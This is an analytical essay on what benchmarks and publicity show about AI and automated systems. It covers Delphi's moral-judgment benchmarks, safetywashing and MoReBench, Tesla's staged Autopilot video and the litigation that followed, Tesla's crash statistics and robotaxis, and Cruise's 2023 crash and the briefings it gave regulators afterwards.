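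Delphi's later history provides some direct evidence for this explanation. The researchers had annotators correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the website, most of them about gender, race or other social identities. They used the corrected answers to train a new model, Delphi+, which failed on 0.7% of the human-rights statements, compared with 1.3% for Delphi. This improvement did not show up on the Norm Bank benchmark, where accuracy in separating bad actions from the rest went from 93.5% to 93.4%.

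A second repair combined Delphi with explicit rules, such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The combined system looked for contradictions between the rules and Delphi's verdicts on the action, its parts and its paraphrases, and chose the verdict that left the fewest unresolved. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on a set of morally charged queries from the website that were difficult for Delphi, but fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. The changes were small, but they went in opposite directions, so accuracy on the Norm Bank was a poor guide even to whether the system was getting better at what the public had complained about.

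### The critics and the reply

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argued that better test questions would not have been enough, because a model trained this way learns to estimate p(j | s), the probability that an annotator would give judgment j about situation s. Even a perfect estimate would be no more informative than a poll of those annotators. The annotators were mostly white and North American, and some of their judgments were hardly about morality. Delphi's answer on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sound medical advice but not a moral criticism of anyone.

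Talat and colleagues objected mainly to the Delphi researchers' description of their system as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning a record of what people believe, because a user who asks whether an action is wrong and reads "it's wrong" has received a prescription. They also argued that societies work out their ethics through debate and dissent, which an average of the opinions held at one moment cannot replace.

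Early visitors to Delphi's website who entered "aborting a baby" got the answer "it's murder". *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that version 1.04 of the website answered "it's acceptable". It would be odd to call this an improvement in accuracy, because a percentage score needs a right answer and Americans disagree about abortion.

Delphi's developers narrowed their claims over time. The first version of their paper, as quoted by Talat and colleagues, set out to assess whether language models could "make moral decisions". The revised version changed this phrase to "predict moral judgments". By 2025, the developers described Delphi as a system trained to predict the judgments of US participants, acknowledged that these participants were mostly educated, white crowdworkers, and said the system "certainly is not ready" to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions.

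Delphi's developers did not accept that the whole project was mistaken. They appealed to the political philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 looking for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. He later added that general principles of justice should correct those judgments. They argued that Delphi does the first of these and that the added rules begin to do the second. They also cited research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds societies agree on many moral questions.

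The reply seems right about easy cases, such as a machine learning from a crowd that spreading fake news is bad. But the researchers also used Delphi to choose the most morally acceptable continuation of a story, and others used it to steer software agents away from harmful actions. In both cases, its output serves as a standard to follow, so the objection of Talat and colleagues still applies, though it matters less if nearly everyone agrees about the actions in question.

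### What an ethics benchmark measures

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. Delphi's score on the Norm Bank rose steadily with more training data, so the benchmark clearly measured something. It is unclear whether this was moral judgment or agreement with a particular group of annotators.

One comparison in the 2025 article makes the second answer more likely. GPT-4 scored 79.5% on the Norm Bank, well below Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that general-purpose models have a limited moral sense. But Delphi had been trained on over a million examples of these annotators' judgments, while GPT-4 was given none. People had also preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to those of philosophy students. Its lower score therefore seems more likely to reflect unfamiliarity with the annotators' habits than worse moral judgment.

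Newer benchmarks vary considerably in the tasks they use. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by a research group working on ethics and language models, describes several kinds. Some give models questionnaires that psychologists designed for people. Others use trolley problems, or real quarrels from Reddit, and compare the model's verdicts with people's. A few also score the reasoning. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar base their complaint about the weight given to verdicts on a survey of 69 papers.

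A model can reach a correct verdict without moral judgment, for example because it memorized the item in training or is responding to particular words. *Discerning What Matters* cites 2022 work by Albrecht and colleagues, who found that models with "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets made basic errors that people rarely make, and that rewording an item without changing its moral content could reverse the verdict.

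A model's score on an ethics benchmark can also reflect its general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) gave each of a large number of language models a single capability score, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and measured how closely results on various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including tests of moral knowledge. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its ethics score rise, and present this as progress on safety without having done any safety work. The paper calls this safetywashing.

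A high correlation suggests that a rising ethics score may add little to what a buyer or regulator already knew from the model's other results. It does not prove that the benchmark is invalid, because a model that understands more about the world may really understand more about morality, just as an adult usually understands more than a child. The correlation also depends on the test. According to MINT, medium-sized models sometimes did better than larger ones on MoReBench, a benchmark that scores reasoning.

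### Finding what matters among the details

The person who writes a test item usually decides in advance what matters in it. In one published item, a technology reviewer receives a product from a popular company, finds it "subpar and potentially harmful to users", and must decide whether to criticise it in public. The writer has already left out unrelated details, named the harm, and reduced the reviewer's options to two. In real life, the reviewer would first have to notice that there was a moral problem.

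Daniel Kilov and his colleagues tested how much this helps models. In the first of two experiments in *Discerning What Matters*, they gave twelve scenarios from published datasets to six language models and to members of the public. Each answer had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion, and mention any missing information. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of these five tasks. No model did significantly worse than the public on any task.

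The second experiment used twelve scenarios from an unpublished collection. The researchers removed morally loaded words and deliberately included irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people judged the results.

The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method, to turn the paired choices into a score for each contestant. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one contestant to the other. In the first experiment, GPT-4o scored 0.33 higher than the human answer, so the odds that a judge would prefer GPT-4o's answer were about 1.39 to 1, or a 58% chance. The table applies the same conversion to the published scores for the first task, which was to identify the relevant features.

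| Model | Chance of beating the public, published scenarios | Chance of beating the public, new scenarios with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

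Four models had beaten the public at this task, but none did so on the new scenarios, and three did worse than the public. Once the models had identified some features, however, they gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did. This fits the idea that the hardest part of the task is identifying the relevant features, which ordinary benchmarks do for the model.

The experiment cannot show that the irrelevant details caused the drop, because the researchers also changed several other things. The new scenarios could not have been in the training data and had no loaded words as clues. Different people wrote the human answers, and most of the judges were British instead of North American. An experiment that added irrelevant details to the old scenarios and changed nothing else would be more informative.

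The judges rated the philosophers no higher than the public on any of the five tasks. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't help with everyday cases. Or perhaps the judges could not recognise better moral reasoning when they read it, in which case their choices are weak evidence about the models too. The study relies on readers' preferences, as the studies of moral advice did, and Kilov and his colleagues acknowledge that differences of style may have influenced those preferences.

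### Models that know more than they write

Seth Lazar, a co-author of that experiment, has since argued that the sceptics went too far. His paper with Menghang Zhu, published in June 2026, re-examines MoReBench, a benchmark of 1,000 dilemmas. For each one, philosophers wrote a rubric listing the points a good analysis should cover. Models write an analysis, and another model checks it against the rubric. Even the strongest models scored well below full marks.

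Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed every consideration they could think of, while the models wrote ordinary answers, which nobody fills with every consideration. So Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write rubrics too. On a sample of 100 cases, the share of the philosophers' points covered, weighted by importance, rose from 70.9% in Claude Opus 4.6's ordinary answers to 89.0% in its rubrics, and from 68.2% to 88.0% for GPT-5.4.

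They also found that 44% of the philosophers' rubrics broke the benchmark's own instruction that each point be general. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' original scores by an average of 18.4 points. In a comparison of 100 cases, the models' rubrics contained 5,748 points that the philosophers' lacked, while the philosophers' contained 2,542 that the models' lacked. A low score on an ethics benchmark can therefore be as misleading as a high one. A regulator who relied on the original MoReBench results might have trusted these models too little.

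Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The rubrics written by Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points, though its ordinary answers covered only 54.4%. Either very small models now have much of this moral knowledge, or any long list will cover most of another. It would help to know how much of one philosopher's rubric another philosopher's would cover. GPT-5.4 also helped to decide which points were unique to one side, and its own rubrics did best in that comparison, with 4.4 unique points for every unique human one, against 2.9 for the next best model. Models sometimes favour their own writing, which may have raised GPT-5.4's score, but all eleven models had more unique points than the philosophers.

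The larger question is which task is closer to how people use chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague gets an ordinary answer, and if that answer leaves out an important consideration, the model's ability to list it in a rubric doesn't help them. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations and organising them into a sound answer are different abilities. Their results are good evidence that the models can list considerations, but they don't show how well a model finds a moral problem that nobody has pointed out, because every MoReBench case is already a dilemma.

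### Steady answers and pliable ones

A model that can identify the relevant considerations might still fail to apply them consistently. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, who found that adding morally irrelevant emotional details to a scenario could shift models' judgments by more than 30%, even when the right answer was fairly clear. Libert and colleagues found larger shifts, but only in scenarios with two defensible options, so the study by Shaw and colleagues suggests that irrelevant details can shift judgments in clear cases too.

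A model that gives consistent answers is not necessarily trustworthy. In a study that MINT describes, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models more than 10,000 disputes from Reddit and asked who was in the wrong. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Claude agreed with its own earlier verdicts at 0.89 and GPT-4 at 0.85, but agreement between different models was never above 0.34 and was sometimes below zero. Llama 2 blamed the person telling the story in 79% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared that person in 87%. At least some of these models consistently gave verdicts that most people would reject.

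Consistency on one test may not carry over to another either. Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete cases. Within each questionnaire, the models' answers were about as consistent as people's. But the values the models endorsed explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgments of the cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people. People evidently don't apply their stated values very well, but these models did worse. Both models are now old, and later ones may do better.

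### Tests that try to break a good performance

Haas and colleagues, who named the facsimile problem, propose two kinds of test for it. An adversarial test is designed to expose imitation by finding conditions in which a model that only reproduces familiar answers would go wrong. A confirmatory test is designed to find positive evidence that the model responds to the features that ought to matter.

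Delphi's record can illustrate both kinds of test. It failed an adversarial test when adding "without apologizing" to "making pancakes" changed its verdict, although the extra words have no moral importance. A confirmatory test can instead add words that do matter. Delphi judged "killing a bear" to be wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" to be okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" to be wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with added context of this sort, and whenever the context moved people's judgments, it moved Delphi's in the same direction.

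Both kinds of test are needed, because the pancakes would never change the answer of a model that ignored all context, and a model that reacted to every added phrase might do well with the bears. Delphi was closer to the second kind of model, and its makers' test had included only additions that were supposed to make a difference.

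## Tesla's self-driving video and the names of its driving software

People who watch a promotional film can't test the system it shows for failures, as anyone could with Delphi once its makers put it online. In October 2016 Tesla released a film of nearly four minutes in which one of its cars drove along side streets and a highway, then into a parking lot. A man sat in the driver's seat but never took the wheel (Carpenter, 2023, *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?*). Viewers first read that he was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was "driving itself". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the film on Twitter with the words "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

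Tesla's customers had a more modest system, Autopilot, which assists the driver by steering within a lane and keeping a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. Engineers class it as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, which means the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible for the car. Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious software for city streets and highways, also needs a supervising driver in customers' cars.

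### How Tesla made the film

In July 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified about the film in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Reuters saw the transcript, and Claims Journal carried its report. Elluswamy said that Musk had asked for a demonstration of the system's capabilities. The team made a 3D map of a fixed route from a house in Menlo Park, California, to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took control during test runs. When the team tried to show the car parking itself with nobody at the wheel, a test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot.

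In the film, the car stopped at a red light and moved off when the light turned green, which the system in customers' cars could not do. When a lawyer asked Elluswamy whether the film showed how a production car performed at the time, he answered, "It does not." He said the aim was to show "what was possible to build into the system".

Musk's emails from the time partly support this defence. Gizmodo Australia, citing Bloomberg, quotes him telling the team that "it is fine to hardcode some of it", because they would later send finished software to customers' cars. He added that he would tell the world "this is what the car *will* be able to do". But Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023) reports that Musk also dictated the film's opening text, and that both this text and his tweet were in the present tense.

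Carmakers often show prototypes, and filming one is not dishonest if the audience knows what it is. Tesla's audience did not know about the map, the interventions or the fence. Even as evidence of what was possible, the film was close to the best-of-ten film in the first section's calculation, which should barely change a viewer's belief. A viewer who thought the car was on an ordinary drive through streets it had never driven would have drawn far too strong a conclusion from the film.

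### What drivers took the names to mean

The best evidence that Tesla's publicity changed people's beliefs concerns the name "Autopilot" rather than the film. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. Each driver heard two of five system names, picked at random, and judged whether various activities would be safe while a system with that name was switched on. The interviewers did not mention the makers or explain what the systems did.

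According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, while none of the other four names got more than 33%. About 800 people judged each name, so a 15-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the other names. Fewer people thought hands-off driving was safe with Cadillac's Super Cruise than with Autopilot, even though Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers to put their hands back on the wheel.

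Because the researchers assigned the names at random, the name must have caused the difference. But by 2018 many Americans had heard of Tesla's Autopilot, and some had presumably seen the film or read about Musk's predictions. The survey therefore measured the combined effect of the word and its reputation. A regulator does not need to separate the two to judge whether Tesla's publicity as a whole misled people, but must separate them to estimate how much a new name would help, because the reputation might outlast the old name.

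Consumer Watchdog's *Misconceptions about Tesla’s Autopilot feature were found to be especially common* reports Tesla's objection that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people with experience of Autopilot. The objection is reasonable, since owners see instructions on the car's screen and learn from using the system. Tesla had commissioned its own survey in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought that the car could drive itself, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling in a lawsuit against Tesla. Most drivers were not confused in this way, but 7% of a million drivers would still be 70,000 people.

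In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems.

| System | Users surveyed | Comfortable treating it as self-driving | Allows long periods with hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise (General Motors) | 200 | 53% | Yes |
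| Autopilot (Tesla) | 202 | 42% | No |
| ProPILOT Assist (Nissan) | 202 | 12% | No |

Super Cruise users felt more comfortable than Autopilot users, which suggests that the name was not the main influence on owners. The difference was probably because Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) also mentions television commercials in which drivers clap along to a song. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Because people were not randomly assigned to cars, the survey cannot separate the effects of design, marketing, age and months of uneventful driving. Uneventful driving may also have mattered, since uneventful use alone was enough to make people stop checking on the robot that fed their cat.

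The 42% is also much higher than the 7% in Germany, but the countries and samples differed. The questions also differed, and a driver can know that a car isn't self-driving and still feel comfortable treating it as if it were.

### The driver who expected his car to stop

George McGee seems to have been in this position. On 25 April 2019 he was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles an hour, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the Tahoe.

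McGee testified that he had known Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, and that watching for stop signs was his job. He also said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. After a lockout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again.

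Musk had said things that could encourage such an expectation. In September 2016 he said that the car's radar could detect something dense in its path even if the cameras did not recognise it, and added, "It actually doesn't matter what the object is." But the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted no evidence that McGee had heard Musk's statements or seen the 2016 film. McGee thought he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel, and he did not believe that Musk had influenced his purchase. He may be wrong about that, since participants in the trolley experiments underestimated how much ChatGPT's advice had influenced them. Still, his opinion does not support a claim that the film caused the crash. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, conceded that she had no scientific study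 or data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users.

The trial in *Benavides v. Tesla* did not have to settle whether it had, because Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claim of negligent misrepresentation in June 2025. Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and neither Angulo nor Benavides had relied on anything Tesla said. She let the jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla's warnings were adequate. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the design claim was that drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not meant to work, including the two-lane road where McGee crashed, and that Autopilot did too little to make sure they were paying attention.

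Tesla's publicity still mattered for punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Bloom let the plaintiffs seek these damages partly because Tesla had made public statements that "arguably misrepresented" Autopilot's limitations. She also relied on evidence that federal crash investigators had warned Tesla about Autopilot's use on unsuitable roads, and that Tesla could have restricted that use.

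In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash on the grounds of design and warnings. It did not find that a video or a product name had misled McGee. It awarded about $43 million in compensation from Tesla and $200 million in punitive damages. According to Insurance Journal (2026), this was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

In a statement reproduced in Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, Tesla called the verdict "wrong" and accused the plaintiffs of blaming the car when the driver had accepted responsibility from the first day. Hawkins's *Tesla asks court to toss wrongful death verdict* reports that Tesla then asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing, among other things, that the plaintiffs should not have been allowed to bring in Musk's past statements. Bloom denied the request in February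 2026.

Tesla appealed. In July a group of business associations supported it in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had wanted Tesla to limit Autopilot to suitable roads, watch the driver with a camera, and brake for obstacles outside the lane. The associations replied that none of this was standard in 2019, and that such braking would cause false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions. Their reply seems stronger on braking than on limiting Autopilot, since a plaintiffs' expert maintained that Tesla already had the technology to restrict it to suitable roads. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a web page that tracks the case, lists the appeal as pending, and its latest entry is the July brief.

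Other courts have ruled both for and against Tesla. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another death in a Tesla, reasoning that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met the standards of the time. Bloom declined to follow that decision because she had more evidence about what Tesla knew. In *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let other plaintiffs pursue misrepresentation claims based partly on the name "Autopilot", because they alleged that someone had relied on at least one misleading statement. The judge decided only whether the complaint was adequate. If the case reaches trial, a jury may have to decide whether Tesla's words changed what a driver believed.

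### California and the word "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took up the simpler question of whether the advertising was misleading. In November 2023 it brought a case against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a passage on Tesla's website that described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla had used that passage from May 2021, nearly five years after the film, and its cars still could not make such trips.

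An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025, found that both names were misleading and broke state law, and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. On 16 December the DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for a month. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

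The case closed on 17 February 2026 with neither licence suspended, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Teoh's survey suggests that dropping the name could affect people who have never used the system. It may have less effect on existing owners, who already know how the car drives.

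The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had also criticised the name, saying it encourages drivers to trust the automation too much. But NHTSA was at least as concerned that the system did most of the driving while only weakly checking whether the driver was watching. Tesla recalled cars with the system in December 2023 in response to NHTSA's preliminary findings. NHTSA later opened a second investigation into whether the recall was adequate, noting 20 crashes since the recall.

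### What Tesla's crash figures measure

Tesla also offers statistics. In October 2016 Musk said that its cars were already safer on Autopilot than human drivers, and the company has long published safety reports on its website. By late 2026 it was advertising that Full Self-Driving had nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter strongly critical of the company. In principle these statistics are much better evidence than a film, because a count over many miles includes the failures, but their value depends on what Tesla counts and what it compares the count with.

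The first difficulty is deciding which crashes to attribute to the software. In McGee's crash, Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact, so a count of only those crashes where the system was on at impact would omit it. Tesla's reports avoid this problem by including any crash in which the system was on during the last five seconds before impact. Motorhead nevertheless says the reports use lax methods and understate crashes.

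The mix of roads matters too, because highways have fewer junctions and no pedestrians. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have one major collision per million miles on highways and four per million elsewhere. If 30% of their miles are on highways, their overall rate is 3.1 per million. A system that is exactly as safe on each kind of road, but does 58% of its miles on highways, has an overall rate of about 2.3, which makes it look 27% safer. The 58% is based on Tesla's October 2026 report, which put 42% of Full Self-Driving miles off highways, up from 36% in November 2025.

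Highway driving alone can't explain a ninefold advantage, because even if the system in the example never left the highway, it would look only about three times as safe as human drivers. Other differences could add to the effect, such as newer cars, more careful owners, and drivers who switch the software off in bad weather. A fair comparison has to match the roads and the kinds of crash, which researchers have done more thoroughly for Waymo's driverless cars.

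More seriously, Tesla's figure measures the software and the supervising driver together. Suppose that once every 50,000 miles the software makes a mistake that would cause a major collision, and that the driver catches 99% of these mistakes. Together they would have one major collision every five million miles. Without the driver, the rate would be a hundred times higher. A good record with a driver supervising is therefore weak evidence that the car can drive itself. If drivers treated it as strong evidence and relaxed, so that they caught only 97% of the mistakes, collisions would triple with no change in the software.

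Federal crash data give some reason for concern. Carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and Motorhead has counted those in which a Tesla driver-assistance system was in use and airbags went off. For the first nine months of 2026, it counted 536 such crashes on highways, up 160% from a year earlier, and 414 on other roads, up 186%. More cars drove more miles with the software on, so most of this growth is not evidence about safety. But Motorhead reports that crashes grew faster than miles, and that Tesla's own reports also show fewer miles per collision.

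Some of that decline may come from the shift towards city streets. At the invented rates above, an increase in the off-highway share of miles from 36% to 42% would raise the overall crash rate by about 9%, even if the software drove just as well. The federal counts also cover Tesla's driver-assistance systems as a group, while the mileage shares cover Full Self-Driving alone, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake.

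### Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel

Tesla's robotaxis should provide a cleaner test, because they carry paying passengers and some have no human supervisor in the car. Tesla began removing its safety monitors on 22 January 2026, and cars without monitors had driven nearly two million miles by the end of September. Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal reports since July 2025, 19 with a monitor in the front seat and 24 without. The 24 all happened from May onwards, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September.

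Twenty-four crashes in two million miles is about one every 83,000 miles. This rate is not comparable to Tesla's figures for major collisions, because companies must report much smaller crashes involving robotaxis, including some that other drivers caused. The monthly counts alone also do not show whether the cars got worse in August or drove more.

Injuries would be easier to compare, but there are too few of them. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the cars without monitors, and it put someone in hospital. Given chance variation, one such crash in two million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from an alarming one in 360,000 miles to a superb one in 79 million. Tesla's driverless record is still too short to justify confidence either way.

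In five of the 43 crashes, a Tesla employee was steering the car remotely when it crashed. In four of these, the remote operator had taken over after the robotaxi stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla still reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. In two of the reports, Tesla did not list a remote operator in the driver field and mentioned one only in the written account of the crash. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, two rival robotaxi companies.

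## Cruise and the crash video shown to regulators

Regulators usually learn about a robotaxi crash from the company that runs the car. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company about 79% owned by General Motors (GM), was in a serious crash in San Francisco. Several agencies left Cruise's briefings without knowing the worst of what the car had done. California had allowed Cruise to expand two months before the crash.

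### The evidence for expansion

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) let Cruise charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Until then it could charge only at night and in part of the city. The commission, which licenses passenger services, approved the expansion by three votes to one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023).

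The commission mostly checked whether Cruise had a complete and reasonable plan for protecting passengers. It had set no minimum level of safety for the cars, and it left California's DMV to assess their technical ability. But it said that Cruise had "a good safety record", with five collisions and no injuries under its driverless permit since June 2022.

San Francisco objected. In seven months of 2022, emergency calls had alerted the city to 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's. The city also calculated that Cruise's cars had injury crashes more often than human drivers. The commission rejected this calculation, partly because it covered only about 790,000 miles and used a national average for comparison. Those are fair criticisms, but such a short record couldn't show that the cars were safe either. Commissioner John Reynolds said in the California Public Utilities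 Commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023) that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers.

Cruise (2023) announced that, over its first million driverless miles, its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers and 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. This comparison was public before the vote, but the commission's resolution does not mention it.

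Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* describes the source of the human figures, a study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018. Two university institutes, working with GM, recorded 5.6 million miles of driving and estimated 64.9 crashes per million miles. This was a much better comparison than a national average, because it matched the city and the type of work and included minor crashes that nobody reports to the police. UMTRI, one of the institutes, presented the study in *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human driver benchmarks* (2023) on 27 September, five days before the crash. Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* used the study's final figures to raise the company's claim to 65% fewer collisions.

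Cruise's cars had 36 collisions in those million miles. A 65% reduction from 64.9 leaves about 23, which implies that Cruise left out about 13. Cruise had a reason to exclude some, because its sensors register light taps that a human driver would never report, but it chose which ones itself. Counting all 36 would make the reduction about 45%. The injury figure is based on even fewer events, about three collisions compared with about twelve expected at the human rate. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but with so few events the true reduction could be anywhere from about 25% to 95%.

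Only five of the 36 collisions involved pedestrians, cyclists or other people outside vehicles, and in all five the person ran into a stationary Cruise car. The million miles therefore provided no evidence about what a Cruise car would do after hitting a pedestrian, just as Winfield's runs with one stand-in provided no evidence about runs with two.

### The crash on 2 October

Cruise later hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to reconstruct the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how the company had dealt with officials. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the commission.

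At about 9:29 p.m., a woman crossed Fifth Street against the signal and paused in the lane next to the Cruise car's. The Cruise car had been tracking her for about 35 seconds. A Nissan in that lane hit her at nearly 22 miles an hour without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise's software had predicted separate paths for the woman and the Nissan but had not accounted for a collision between them.

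She landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it struck her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking the moment she landed to avoid her, and concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. The car began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact, which slowed it only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles an hour.

The Cruise car's left front wheel ran over the woman. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Quinn Emanuel heard that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had said the next day that it was good the car stopped when it did, because the cars would otherwise travel up to 100 feet or a full block looking for a safe place to pull over.

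### Why pulling over was the wrong response

The software's response to a collision depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. It should have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but it classified this one as a side collision, so it tried to pull over to the outermost lane. Just before impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car rather than in front of it. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software did not treat this as a place to stop.

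Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions. A car that stops in traffic may cause another crash or block an ambulance, and San Francisco had complained about Cruise cars that did such things. Pulling over served a moral purpose, but only if nobody was under the car. The software had not registered that the woman was there, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time.

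Ethical competence includes noticing what matters, and a person under the car matters more than anything else in the situation. The software's failure to locate her correctly can therefore be seen as a failure of ethical competence as well as perception, even though it would probably have made an emergency stop if it had located her correctly. Noticing what matters was also the hardest part for the language models that Kilov and his colleagues tested.

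The car also handled uncertainty badly. It tracked a pedestrian until 0.3 seconds before the impact, then lost her. A human driver could have suspected where she was without seeing her. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed some kind of impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating".

Driving on with a person underneath would be far worse than blocking a lane for a few minutes. If it were a thousand times worse, to use an invented figure, the car should stay where it is unless the chance that someone is underneath is below one in a thousand. Just after the car had hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, the chance was far higher than that. The rule seems to have relied on the software's best guess about which side of the car was hit, without allowing for the harm a wrong guess could do. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles and wrote an update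 that would have kept the car still in this crash.

### Who saw what on 3 October

The first news stories blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise's executives were intent on correcting this, and they had a short clip showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first. But at 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues on an internal channel that the car had moved again with her underneath. By 6:28 a.m., staff also had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the car dragging her. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the first briefing.

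Cruise's staff planned to show officials the full video, let "the video speak for itself", and wait for questions. The engineer who played it was working from home with a poor internet connection. The table is based on Quinn Emanuel's account.

| Audience | What they saw | Whether they learned of the dragging that day |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A clip that ended at about the moment the Cruise car reached the woman | No. Cruise told them that the car had stopped immediately |
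| Mayor's office | The full video, with connection faults | The adviser noticed that the car moved again, but nobody discussed the dragging |
| NHTSA, the federal regulator | An interrupted video, which the engineer reportedly paused at the impact and never resumed | Not in the meeting. Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
| DMV | Disputed. Most Cruise staff who attended said the full video, with faults; the DMV said the footage ended at the first stop | No. Cruise sent the full video on 13 October |
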